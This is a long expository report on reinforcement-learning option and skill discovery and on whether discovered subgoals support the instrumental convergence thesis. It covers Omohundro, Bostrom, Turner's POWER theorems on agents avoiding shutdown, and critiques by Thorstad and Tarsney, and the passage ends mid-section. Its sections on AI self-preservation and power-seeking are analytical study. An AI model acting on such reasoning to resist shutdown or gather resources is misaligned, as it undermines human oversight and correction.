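# What option and skill discovery methods in reinforcement learning learn as subgoals, and what this shows about instrumental convergence

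## Options, skills, and the claim that different goals lead to the same subgoals

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a computer program or a robot learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Long tasks are hard to learn one small movement at a time, so researchers have built methods that let an agent find its own intermediate aims, such as reaching a doorway or grasping an object, practise them, and then combine them into longer plans. This work is called option discovery or skill discovery.

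The instrumental convergence thesis, from philosophy and AI safety, holds that some intermediate aims help with most final goals, and that most capable agents will therefore pursue them whatever their final goals are. The usual examples are staying in operation and acquiring resources. The thesis's best-known defenders had in mind machines far more capable than programs that learn to cross mazes. Still, option discovery programs select subgoals in environments small enough for a person to inspect the selection. How much the selected subgoals bear on the thesis depends largely on the rule used to select them.

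### States, actions and rewards

At each time step, the agent is in some state, such as a cell of a maze or the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. The agent chooses an action, and the environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The move from one state to the next is called a transition, and the environment's rules determine its probability given the current state and action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns probabilities to the available actions in each state.

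The agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead it effectively looks. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 delayed by ten steps is worth about 0.35 now, and one delayed by a hundred steps is worth almost nothing. With γ = 0.99, they are worth about 0.90 and 0.37. An agent with the lower setting has little reason to prepare for anything a hundred steps away, so the discount factor matters for any claim that agents will stockpile or protect themselves for later use. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards the agent can expect from there on.

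Reward usually comes from a task that somebody has set, such as the score in a game. Reward that comes from the agent's own experience, such as a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, is called intrinsic reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, illustrate the difference with two students who have the same mathematics homework, one who finds it interesting and one who wants the grade.

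### What an option is

The standard definition of a reusable behaviour comes from Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which the option may start, π is the policy that chooses actions while it runs, and β is a stopping rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. For example, an option for opening a door may start wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. After each step, the option either continues or ends according to the stopping rule, and when it ends the agent chooses again. A single action counts as an option that always lasts one step, so a higher-level policy can choose among single actions and longer behaviours in the same way.

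Many later methods train one network for all the behaviours and feed it a label or vector, z, along with the state. With z set to 1, a simulated robot might run left, and with z set to 2, it might roll over. A "skill" here is the behaviour that a given z produces. A subgoal is the state, set of states or change of state that an option or skill is trained to bring about.

In 1999, people still chose the subgoals. Sutton and colleagues used a grid of rooms joined by hallways and gave each option a bonus of 1 for ending in its target hallway and 0 for ending anywhere else outside the room. The agent moved at random, with no task and no other reward, and the values it learned for the hallway subgoals came close to the correct ones. An agent could therefore learn options for reaching known subgoals, at least in a small grid. Sutton and colleagues state that they take the subgoals as given and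 do not address where they come from.

### The discovery loop and the rule that drives it

Most later work tries to fill that gap. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of the field, fits the field's methods into one loop. The agent gathers experience, which the method uses to choose what its options should achieve. The method then trains each option and works out where it may start and when it should stop. Finally, the agent improves the higher-level policy that decides when to use which option, and the loop repeats with better data. In the survey's example, a robot needs to pick things up, so the method identifies grasping as a useful subgoal and defines a reward for holding the object. Training produces a policy that earns the reward, a start set (the object is near) and a stopping rule (the object is in the hand). The robot then learns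 when grasping is useful by practicing the wider task. Some methods choose their subgoals once and keep them fixed, while others revise them each time through the loop.

For this report, the most important step is choosing what each option should achieve. A method makes this choice using a discovery criterion, a rule or objective that can come from several sources.

Some methods find subgoals from the shape of the environment. They represent it as a graph in which each state is a point and a line joins two points whenever one action can lead from one to the other. A method can then search the graph for bottleneck states, which many routes between different regions must pass through, or for the states with the highest betweenness, which lie most often on the shortest paths between other states. Spectral methods instead use the eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the graph's connections.

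Other methods use an information objective. They reward a skill when a trained network can identify it from the states the agent reaches. Nobody specifies a target state, and the skills become more distinct during training until they are easy to tell apart.

Other methods learn subgoals or options from the task reward. In feudal methods, a "manager" network learns from the task reward to set subgoals for a "worker" network, which gets its own reward for meeting them. The option-critic instead adjusts the options' policies and stopping rules directly to increase the task reward.

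More recently researchers have turned to language models, which can judge an agent's behaviour or write the code for an option's reward.

These sources differ sharply as evidence about what agents want. A method that ranks states by betweenness will return the doorways in any building that has them, because its designer told it to look for states that lie between other states. The result is a fact about the building, but it is still relevant. Klissarov and colleagues point out that bottlenecks reflect how states connect and not what the task rewards, so the same few states often help across a whole family of tasks. That supports the claim that common stepping stones exist, but leaves open whether an agent given a task and no such instruction would single them out.

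Sutton and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot with an option for docking with its battery charger. The option starts when the charger is in sight and ends when the robot has docked. The docking policy in this example is handcrafted, although an onlooker could easily describe the robot as looking after itself.

With an information objective, the designer specifies a property rather than a place, so the places that skills reach can be surprising. The designer still chose the property, however. Task reward gives the most direct evidence about what agents pursue, but two problems can weaken it. First, the task may already reward the supposedly instrumental thing, as when a game ends at the player's death and every further second alive earns points. Second, reward doesn't push an agent to form separate subgoals, since single actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, as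 Klissarov and colleagues note. An agent may cross a doorway every time without having an option that ends there. People often write about money, keys, food and rivals, so a language model that proposes "find food first" may be repeating common advice about survival.

### Information, measured in bits

Information objectives recur throughout this literature, and they are easy to misread without a little arithmetic. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

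H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the base-two logarithm gives the answer in bits. (Natural logarithms give nats, each worth about 1.44 bits.) A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely possibilities has 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other:

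I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

It is zero when the two variables are independent, because knowing one then tells nothing about the other.

Suppose an agent with four skills starts in the middle of a square room and chooses one skill uniformly at random, so the choice has 2 bits of entropy. An observer sees only where the agent ends up. If each skill leads to a different corner, the observer can always tell which skill was used, and the mutual information between skill and final state is 2 − 0 = 2 bits. If two skills end at the same spot by the north wall and the other two at the same spot by the south wall, the observer can only narrow the four skills to two. That leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If all four skills end at the center of the room, the mutual information is zero.

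That calculation does not depend on distance. Four corners ten metres apart give 2 bits, and so do four marks ten centimetres apart, provided the observer can distinguish them. Klissarov and colleagues report that skills from these methods do tend to stay within a small area. The calculation also does not depend on survival. If we replace one corner with a state in which the robot has switched itself off for good, the total for a single run of a skill is still 2 bits, because "off" is as easy to recognise as a corner.

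A related quantity, empowerment, comes closer to an everyday notion of power. Potential empowerment is the most information that an agent's choices could carry about its future state, given its current state. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular set of learned skills actually carries about that future state. A robot in a state with high potential empowerment may not have learned any skills that exploit it.

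### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro brought the idea into AI safety. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include drives to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification, protect themselves, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

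Omohundro's favourite illustration is a robot built to play chess. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) argues that if somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own measure, and the robot will act to prevent it. The robot will also try to get space, time, matter and free energy, because they make almost any goal easier to achieve, and nothing in its goal makes it avoid hurting people on the way. The argument uses nothing specific to chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) states the general form, which is that most goals need physical and computational resources and more resources usually allow better outcomes, so a system that maximises expected utility will develop subgoals that concern resources.

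The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and most quoted wording. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he claims that achieving several instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for many final goals and in many situations, and concludes that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

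He was uneasy about the word "drive". People do not have a drive to file their tax returns, he observed, yet filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies, because it prevents trouble that would interfere with nearly all their other goals. The comparison helps in interpreting experiments, because an instrumental subgoal need not look like an urge, and an agent should drop it once it stops helping.

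Bostrom qualifies the thesis in ways that matter for testing it. The case for self-preservation assumes a final goal that extends some way into the future. Software that can copy itself may not need to preserve any particular copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence, and one that can't easily gather or convert resources may rightly decide that getting more is not worth the effort. Bostrom also expects more intelligent agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more often, so he concentrates on hypothetical superintelligence. A simple learner that ignores a useful resource is therefore weak evidence against the thesis, because it may never have found out what the resource was for.

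The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates two claims in Bostrom's sentence. He calls the first Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would increase an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He calls the conclusion Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. The first claim does not guarantee the second. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents have several goals at once, and a means to one may conflict with another.

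Thorstad uses the name Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for the much stronger claim that agents would pursue instrumental subgoals to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Wanting a monthly salary, for example, is much weaker than wanting to run the world. He argues that the leading defences of the instrumental convergence thesis do not establish this stronger claim, which arguments for existential catastrophe need.

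This split matches the kinds of study available. Analyzing a graph, or doing an exact calculation on a known environment, can support or undermine Goal Realization in that environment, because it shows whether some states help with many goals. It cannot show what an agent will do, so testing Goal Pursuit requires training or running agents and observing them. Most of these experiments cannot test Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because a maze with a single agent has no other agent to disempower.

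### What it means for a subgoal to resemble power

Much of the disagreement about whether agents seek power comes from different meanings of "power". Thorstad complains that few versions of the power-seeking argument define the term at any length. Three meanings need separate tests when judging discovered subgoals: usefulness across tasks, the futures an agent can reach, and worldly power, which covers resources, self-preservation and control over others.

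The most modest property is usefulness across tasks, which a state has if being there helps with many different goals. Turner and colleagues formalise this idea with POWER, which averages the best achievable value of a state over many reward functions. An agent could seek this kind of power for almost any goal, including, in Thorstad's examples, benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. Evidence for this kind of usefulness should come from tasks that were not used to choose the subgoal. Suppose two rooms of equal size are joined by one door, and the start and goal are placed at random. The goal is in the other room about half the time, and the agent must then use the door. If every goal is in the starting room, the door does not help. So if a subgoal helps only on the tasks its designer chose, that counts against its being broadly useful, and a report that a subgoal is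 "generally useful" means little unless it gives the range of tasks.

A state's reachable futures are the different outcomes the agent could still bring about from it. States with more reachable futures are often more useful, but not always. In a grid where the agent moves in four directions, a cell in the middle of a room has four neighbours and a doorway has two, so the doorway offers fewer futures one step ahead, even though far more journeys depend on it. Over a long enough horizon, this difference disappears in a maze where the agent can undo every move, because each cell can be reached from all the others. Differences remain where some moves are irreversible, such as a fall into a pit. Options support the claim if they end in states from which the agent can bring about more outcomes than it could from ordinary states, over a stated horizon. Options that end in dead ends, far corners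 or poses from which a robot cannot get up count against it. If the training objective itself rewarded reachable outcomes, a positive result shows little more than that the optimisation worked.

Most people who worry about AI have worldly power in mind, which is different from having many reachable futures. The literature on empowerment makes it easy to conflate the two. Aubret and colleagues, summarising that literature, link empowerment to the wish for money and social status, to an animal's will to dominate its pack, and to the need to keep blood sugar up, on the grounds that each widens what an agent can do. The connection is plausible, but it depends on the environment. Coins that buy nothing don't give an agent more options, and a robot docked at its charger is preserving itself even though it can do very little for the next hour.

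An experiment can show agents seeking worldly power only if the environment contains something to hoard, some way to die or be switched off, or somebody else to control. If it contains none of these, their absence from the discovered subgoals isn't evidence for or against convergence. If it does, the evidence for convergence would be that agents with different final goals all acquire the resource or avoid the shutdown, even though they aren't directly rewarded for it. One agent that fetches a key because its task lies behind a locked door shows only ordinary planning, since convergence requires several agents with unrelated tasks. It also helps to make the resource useless and see whether agents still collect it. An agent that stops was treating the resource as a means, while one that continues has formed a habit or come to value the resource for itself, and instrumental convergence explains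 neither.

Evidence against Goal Pursuit takes more care to produce, because Bostrom's qualifications allow for many exceptions. He would expect an agent to leave resources alone when taking them uses up more than it gains. The claim would be damaged if a range of agents left a resource alone even though they had been shown to be able to use it and taking it would bring them a net benefit within their own horizon.

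## What the theorems about power prove and leave open

Goal Realization, the claim that certain things help with most goals, can be stated mathematically when the environment is small enough to write down. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for finite Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are environments with a limited number of states where the next state depends only on the current state and action. They ask which actions are optimal under most reward functions. Their agent sees the whole state and always acts optimally, which they treat as a reasonable model of a highly intelligent agent. They trained no agents, so the results cannot test Goal Pursuit.

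### POWER and a worked example

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state s, they draw reward functions at random, work out the optimal value of s under each, and average the results. They subtract the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't affect it. They also rescale the total so that it does not grow without limit as the discount factor approaches 1:

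POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a randomly drawn reward function, V\*(s, γ) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can collect from s under R, and E is the average over draws of R. The future rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³, …, which sum to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the sum of discounted rewards into a weighted average. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

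Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent receives the same reward R(s) at every future step whatever it does. The formula then gives R(s), which averages 1/2. Now suppose the agent can either stay in its current state forever or move to a second state and stay there forever. An optimal agent picks the state with the higher reward. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so the POWER of the current state is 2/3.

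By the same reasoning, an agent with n lasting choices, all one step away, has a POWER of n/(n + 1). A third choice raises POWER from 2/3 to 3/4, while a tenth adds less than 0.01. The second choice is worth less if the agent can visit the neighbouring state but not stay there. Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) here, which falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because when the neighbouring state has the better reward, the agent can collect it only on every other step.

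How often it is best to keep options open also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Turner (2019) describes a game in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an essay written to accompany the paper. The agent can either eat candy or wait, and if it waits, it can then choose between chocolate and hugging a friend. Candy, chocolate and the hug each last forever. An agent with γ near 0 compares only the next rewards, so candy and waiting are equally likely to be best. With γ near 1, waiting is best for two thirds of reward functions, because two of the three permanent outcomes require it.

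A dead end would also have low potential empowerment. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER because empowerment must be calculated for a fixed number of steps, and in some environments its value alternates depending on whether that number is odd or even. Empowerment also leaves out the states an agent passes through before the last step. An agent that can choose its middle and final states independently may have the same empowerment as one whose first choice determines both, although the first agent can satisfy more goals.

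### The symmetry argument

POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions it averages over. If those functions reward only shutdown, the shutdown state has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore used the symmetry of the environment to make an argument that did not rest on one convenient distribution.

An agent at a fork can go left, which leads permanently to room A, or right, which leads to a junction where it can settle permanently in room B or room C. The agent cares only about its long-run average reward. If the rewards are 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, going left is optimal. Swapping the rewards of A and B makes going right optimal. The same swap turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right. Because repeating the swap restores the original function, different left-favouring functions become different right-favouring ones, so left-favouring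 functions can't outnumber right-favouring ones. Going right is also optimal when C has the highest reward, so of the six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the rooms, two favour left and four favour right.

The general theorem replaces the rooms with visit distributions, which record how much discounted time the agent spends in each state under a given policy. One branch contains a copy of another if swapping the labels of some states turns every visit distribution available in the smaller branch into one available in the larger. If this holds, and the agent can't enter either branch by another route, the pairing argument works for every discount factor, so for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger branch as favour the smaller.

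Requiring an exact copy is strict, because a little irregular randomness in how the states connect can break it. Turner and colleagues prove a result that is easier to apply for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, because it compares only the sets of states in which the agent could end up cycling forever.

In these theorems, "most" refers to a count of permutations, with each weighted equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations may be more likely than others in practice. Much of the later dispute is about this equal weighting.

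### Shutdown as a dead end

An MDP usually represents shutdown as a terminal state, one that leads only to itself. Suppose a far-sighted agent could settle permanently in shutdown or in any of 99 other states, and the rewards of all 100 states are independent and identically distributed. Shutdown is then the best of these states for only 1% of reward functions.

Turner's essay analyzes a tic-tac-toe position, assigning random rewards to the final boards instead of the usual reward for winning. All but one of the available moves end the game immediately. The remaining move keeps five final boards within reach. For an agent that cares enough about the future, this move is optimal for 50% of reward functions, while each of the others is optimal for 10%. Similarly, in Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of other endings available. Turner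 and colleagues conclude that avoiding immediate death is optimal for most reward functions on the game's states, and nearly all of these functions look nothing like the real score.

The theorem is about where agents end up, and it applies to every individual state where an agent could stay forever. For example, most goals would not have a robot idle forever on one particular spot in the middle of a room, though the robot may still cross that spot. Shutdown differs only because the agent can't leave it, so an agent whose goal requires ending up elsewhere has to avoid entering it at all. The proof doesn't require the agent to fear death or place special value on staying switched on, but it does assume that shutdown is one of many outcomes and no more likely than the others to get a high reward. A designer who deliberately rewards shutdown has chosen one of the uncommon permutations.

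### When the state with more POWER is a detour

Turner's essay originally claimed, without qualification, that optimal policies tend to seek power. The AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed that he had misinterpreted one of his results, and he withdrew the general claim. He illustrated the problem with a choice between trade school and a college that leads to either of two careers.

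Suppose college leads to two careers, and trade school leads directly to a third, but trade school graduates can still go to college afterwards. Trade school leaves three careers open and college only two, so trade school has more POWER. Yet anyone who wants one of the two college careers would waste time going to trade school first. Turner and colleagues calculate a case of this kind in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3. The action with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

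The two measures can rank options differently because POWER averages how well the agent can do, while an action's chance of being optimal depends on how often it beats the alternatives. A skewed reward distribution can also make the rankings differ. In another of Turner's examples, a path with no further choices has about a 91% chance of being optimal, even though the alternative leads to a state where the agent still has a choice. High POWER therefore doesn't guarantee that a state is a good subgoal. The firmer results are about forks, where taking one branch closes off the other.

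### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimal behaviour in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). Turner summarises the result in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), writing that a wide range of "retargetable" procedures produce the same tendencies. A procedure is retargetable if changing a parameter, such as the reward function, redirects it from one outcome to another.

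An agent at the fork with rooms A, B and C might pick at random among the rooms whose reward is at least 2, and so often end up in the second-best room. But swapping the rewards of two rooms also swaps the agent's chances of choosing them, so across all six assignments it still ends up on the right twice as often as on the left. The pairing argument depends only on this effect of swapping rewards. Turner and Tadepalli also prove lower bounds on the tendency to choose the larger branch, and this tendency grows stronger as that branch offers more options.

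Learning can break the assumption, because an agent can't respond to a reward it never finds. Turner and colleagues give an extreme example. In one state, half of an astronomical number of actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, nearly all the actions lead to the same outcome, but two particular actions each lead to a different one. An optimal agent has more POWER in the second state because it can choose among three outcomes instead of two. A learner that tries actions at random will almost certainly never discover the two rare outcomes, so the first state gives it more control in practice. For such a learner, they suggest calculating POWER from the policies it knows. An option discovery method that ignores a rarely found key may be choosing sensibly by that measure.

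Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár study trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Many goals can fit the rewards an agent received in training, because they differ only in situations that never came up. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent has learned one of these goals and prove, under further simplifying assumptions, that it is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. This result takes account of training, but it still assumes that training produces an agent that competently pursues a goal in unfamiliar situations.

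Turner came to doubt that assumption. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the essay gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does. In training, reward determines which behaviours the algorithm strengthens, and the finished network need not represent the reward or try to maximise it. Counting reward functions is therefore a poor guide to what trained networks will do. He says his work with Tadepalli treats reward more realistically.

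The note does not invalidate the theorems, which remain good evidence about which states are useful. They are much weaker evidence about what behaviour agents will learn, except perhaps for programs that search for the plan with the highest score under an explicit reward function.

### What counts as a different state

The theorems compare the futures open to an agent, so the results can change with how the modeler divides the world into states. In a forum discussion of Turner's essay *MDPs are not subjective*, one commenter imagined an environment that keeps a log of every action the agent takes. Two different histories can then never lead to the same state, because their logs differ. If the agent always has the same number of actions available, the graph of states becomes a tree that branches identically everywhere. With independent, identically distributed rewards, every state then has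 the same POWER.

The commenter's more concrete example was a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far. If that includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window, the chatbot can always reach new states, so losing the customer doesn't reduce its POWER.

Turner accepted the calculation but rejected the conclusion that the choice of states is arbitrary. He argued that the environment's dynamics and the agent's design (what it observes and which actions it can output) determine the graph. A log that keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent has been blown up is unusual, because the agent can still affect the state by "acting", which would not happen with an ordinary security camera. Turner also pointed out that rewards defined over a complete log can favour any sequence of actions, so it is true that most of these rewards give no common reason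 to stay alive.

The commenter objected that a passive log, which changes nothing else in the world, shouldn't be able to remove instrumental convergence. This seems right if the thesis is about goals that people or training processes are likely to produce, since those rarely concern the exact contents of a log. Turner agreed that likely goals have more structure than random ones and that convergence could reappear among them. But the shape of the graph isn't enough to show this without an account of which goals are likely and why.

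Thorstad exploits the same weakness in reverse. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move between freely but never leave, and where it does nothing consequential. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the symmetry theorem implies that most reward functions favour going in. Either this prediction is reliable, and designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

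The economist could avoid this problem by counting only differences that matter to the goals in question, but the theorems don't specify which differences those are. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who reviewed Turner's essay, had made a related criticism: an MDP of this kind treats the world as a single object with no parts, which makes it hard to describe resources or several agents competing for them. He contrasted it with a real-time strategy game, where units and buildings come and go but a few resource counts determine what a player can do much later. Anyone who wants to influence distant events has to compete for those few quantities. Turner agreed with the criticism. Wentworth's account would also give a more useful prediction about subgoals, because researchers could look for nearby quantities on which many distant outcomes depend.

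### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) avoids some of these difficulties by starting from final outcomes. The agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches an outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and a position is more powerful if it offers a wider range of lotteries.

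He then imagines a "random agent", which maximises expected utility but whose utilities come from a distribution we know almost nothing about. The distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney proves the following about its choice between two positions:

| How the more powerful position compares with the other | What a random agent does |
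|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones | Is more likely to choose it |
| It extends the range of lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| It offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it |
| It extends the range in every direction, once we swap the labels of some outcomes | Is more likely to choose it |

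The first row covers survival, with some idealisation. A destroyed agent gets a single lottery, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. Free information is similar, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy or computing power might fit the second row if they improved the agent's chances at everything.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial, since an extra ability can't hurt an agent that gives up nothing to have it. Tarsney grants that the proofs for the first two rows are elementary, but replies that they also imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept at least a small risk to get there. The size of that risk depends on the agent's utilities, which the theorems don't specify.

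Real choices seldom fit any row of the table, because each path usually closes off something that the other keeps. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible positions can settle these cases. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and gives the other nine equal chances. A second position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can rule out the bad outcome there, while the second leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second position, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Unless we know whether agents tend to like most outcomes or only a few, we can't say which position most of them would choose.

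The uncertainty shrinks when one of the positions comes close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than that, so most would be tempted to pursue it unless their prospects were already very good or they had to give up a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict more about a superhuman agent with a good chance of near-total control than about an agent in a world like ours, where many others hold power and pursuing it is risky. The mazes used in option discovery mostly resemble neither case, since the agent has no rivals and often nothing to lose.

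One agent's power in this sense also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

### From useful to pursued

Even a complete ranking would not show that Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization. Thorstad argues that facts about permutations are "motivationally inert", because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearranged versions of them. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, without making him any more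 likely to commit a crime.

The best reply is that the count was meant for cases where we know little about an agent's goals. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that designers may find it hard to specify one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. Tarsney likewise doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random. Thorstad's point then applies to any agent whose training we understand well enough to know which goals the training favours. It is much weaker for a maze experiment where the researchers place the goals at random, because they have chosen to give the permutations equal weight.

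Thorstad also objects that avoiding shutdown is much less than disempowering humanity. The theorems concern avoiding shutdown, while Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Gallow, whose formal work finds some bias towards keeping options open, argues that removing humans might close options off, since the agent would have fewer other agents to interact with.

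### What to expect of discovered subgoals

The theorems' predictions are clearest where moves are irreversible. If a maze has many places where an agent can settle, entering a pit with no way out will be the best choice for few randomly placed goals. Options that avoid the pit, or any other state that works like shutdown, should therefore be useful for many tasks.

The predictions are much weaker where the agent can undo its moves. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ = 0.999, the POWER of two cells twenty reversible steps apart can differ by at most 0.02. For an agent this far-sighted, a doorway can have only slightly more POWER than a nearby corner.

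The doorway can still be useful, because many journeys pass through it. Turner's essay compares this to driving to the nearest airport, which is a good first step towards most randomly chosen places on Earth, but not for someone whose private jet can take off from anywhere. So whether a place is a useful step towards many goals may depend on the agent's abilities.

In a comment on the essay, Turner notes that an agent won't necessarily go out of its way to reach a state just because that state has more resources. Agents also use up their power, as consumers earn money to spend it, and in his examples staying forever in the state with the most options is rarely optimal. The theorems therefore give no reason to expect an agent to make a detour for a key that opens nothing the agent wants.

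## Bottleneck states found by analysing how an environment is connected

In a maze where the agent can undo every move, a doorway is useful because of the journeys that pass through it. One of the oldest families of option discovery methods searches for such bottleneck states. In the typical recipe that Klissarov and colleagues give, the method picks a bottleneck state b and defines an option that can start anywhere, gets a reward of 1 for reaching b, and ends there. Methods in this family differ mainly in how they pick b.

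### Comparing successes with failures

In 2001, Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto proposed comparing an agent's successful attempts at a task with its failures. A trajectory is the sequence of states the agent visits during one attempt. As Klissarov and colleagues present the method, each state s gets a score called its diverse density:

DD(s) = ∏ P(s ∈ τ⁺) × ∏ (1 − P(s ∈ τ⁻))

The first product runs over the successful trajectories τ⁺ and the second over the failed ones τ⁻. P(s ∈ τ) is the number of times s appears in a trajectory divided by the trajectory's length. States that score above a threshold become subgoals.

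Suppose a room with cells A and B leads through a door D to a second room with cells E and F and the goal G. The agent succeeds twice, by the routes A–D–E–G and B–D–F–G, and fails once, by the route A–B–A–B. The door makes up a quarter of each successful trajectory and none of the failed one, so it scores 1/4 × 1/4 × 1 = 1/16. Cells A, B, E and F are each absent from at least one successful trajectory, so they score 0. The goal also scores 1/16, but it is already the agent's target. If the failed route had been A–D–A–B, the door's score would drop to 3/64. If the goal had been in the first room in even one successful attempt, and the agent had reached it without using the door, the door's score would drop to 0.

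Diverse density therefore finds states that matter for one task. Klissarov and colleagues describe a later variant that looks for states the agent visits repeatedly while solving many goal-reaching tasks in the same environment. This is closer to what Goal Realization needs, but Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, object that the agent must find the best policy for each of those tasks before it can extract any subgoals.

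### Cutting the map in two

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, treat a bottleneck as the border between two well-connected regions. Their algorithm records the agent's moves as a graph and chooses a source state and a target state. It then finds the cheapest set of links whose removal would separate them. If U is the part of the graph that contains the source, the cost of a cut is

Cut(U) = Σ c(i, j), summed over links from a state i in U to a state j outside it,

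where c(i, j) is the fraction of the agent's visits to i that led straight to j. The states just across the cheapest cut become candidate subgoals.

The cut that removes the fewest links can be useless, because it may only separate a corner cell, which has just two links in a grid. Q-Cut therefore accepts a cut only if the product of the two parts' sizes, divided by the number of links between them, exceeds a threshold. For two rooms of 25 cells joined by one doorway cell, a cut at the doorway gives 25 × 26 / 1 = 650, while cutting off a corner gives 1 × 50 / 2 = 25.

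The source and target depend on the task. In the two-room mazes, Menache and colleagues used a random state in the starting room as the source and the goal in the other room as the target, because they wanted to find the bottlenecks along the agent's route.

A cut of the whole map can miss bottlenecks that matter locally. Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning*, give the example of an open grid with one shortcut between two distant cells. Any cut of the full graph either misses the shortcut or includes many ordinary cells along with it. Their algorithm, L-Cut, instead builds a small graph from the agent's last 500 or so moves and looks for a division into blocks A and B with a low value of

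NCut(A, B) = cut(A, B)/vol(A) + cut(B, A)/vol(B).

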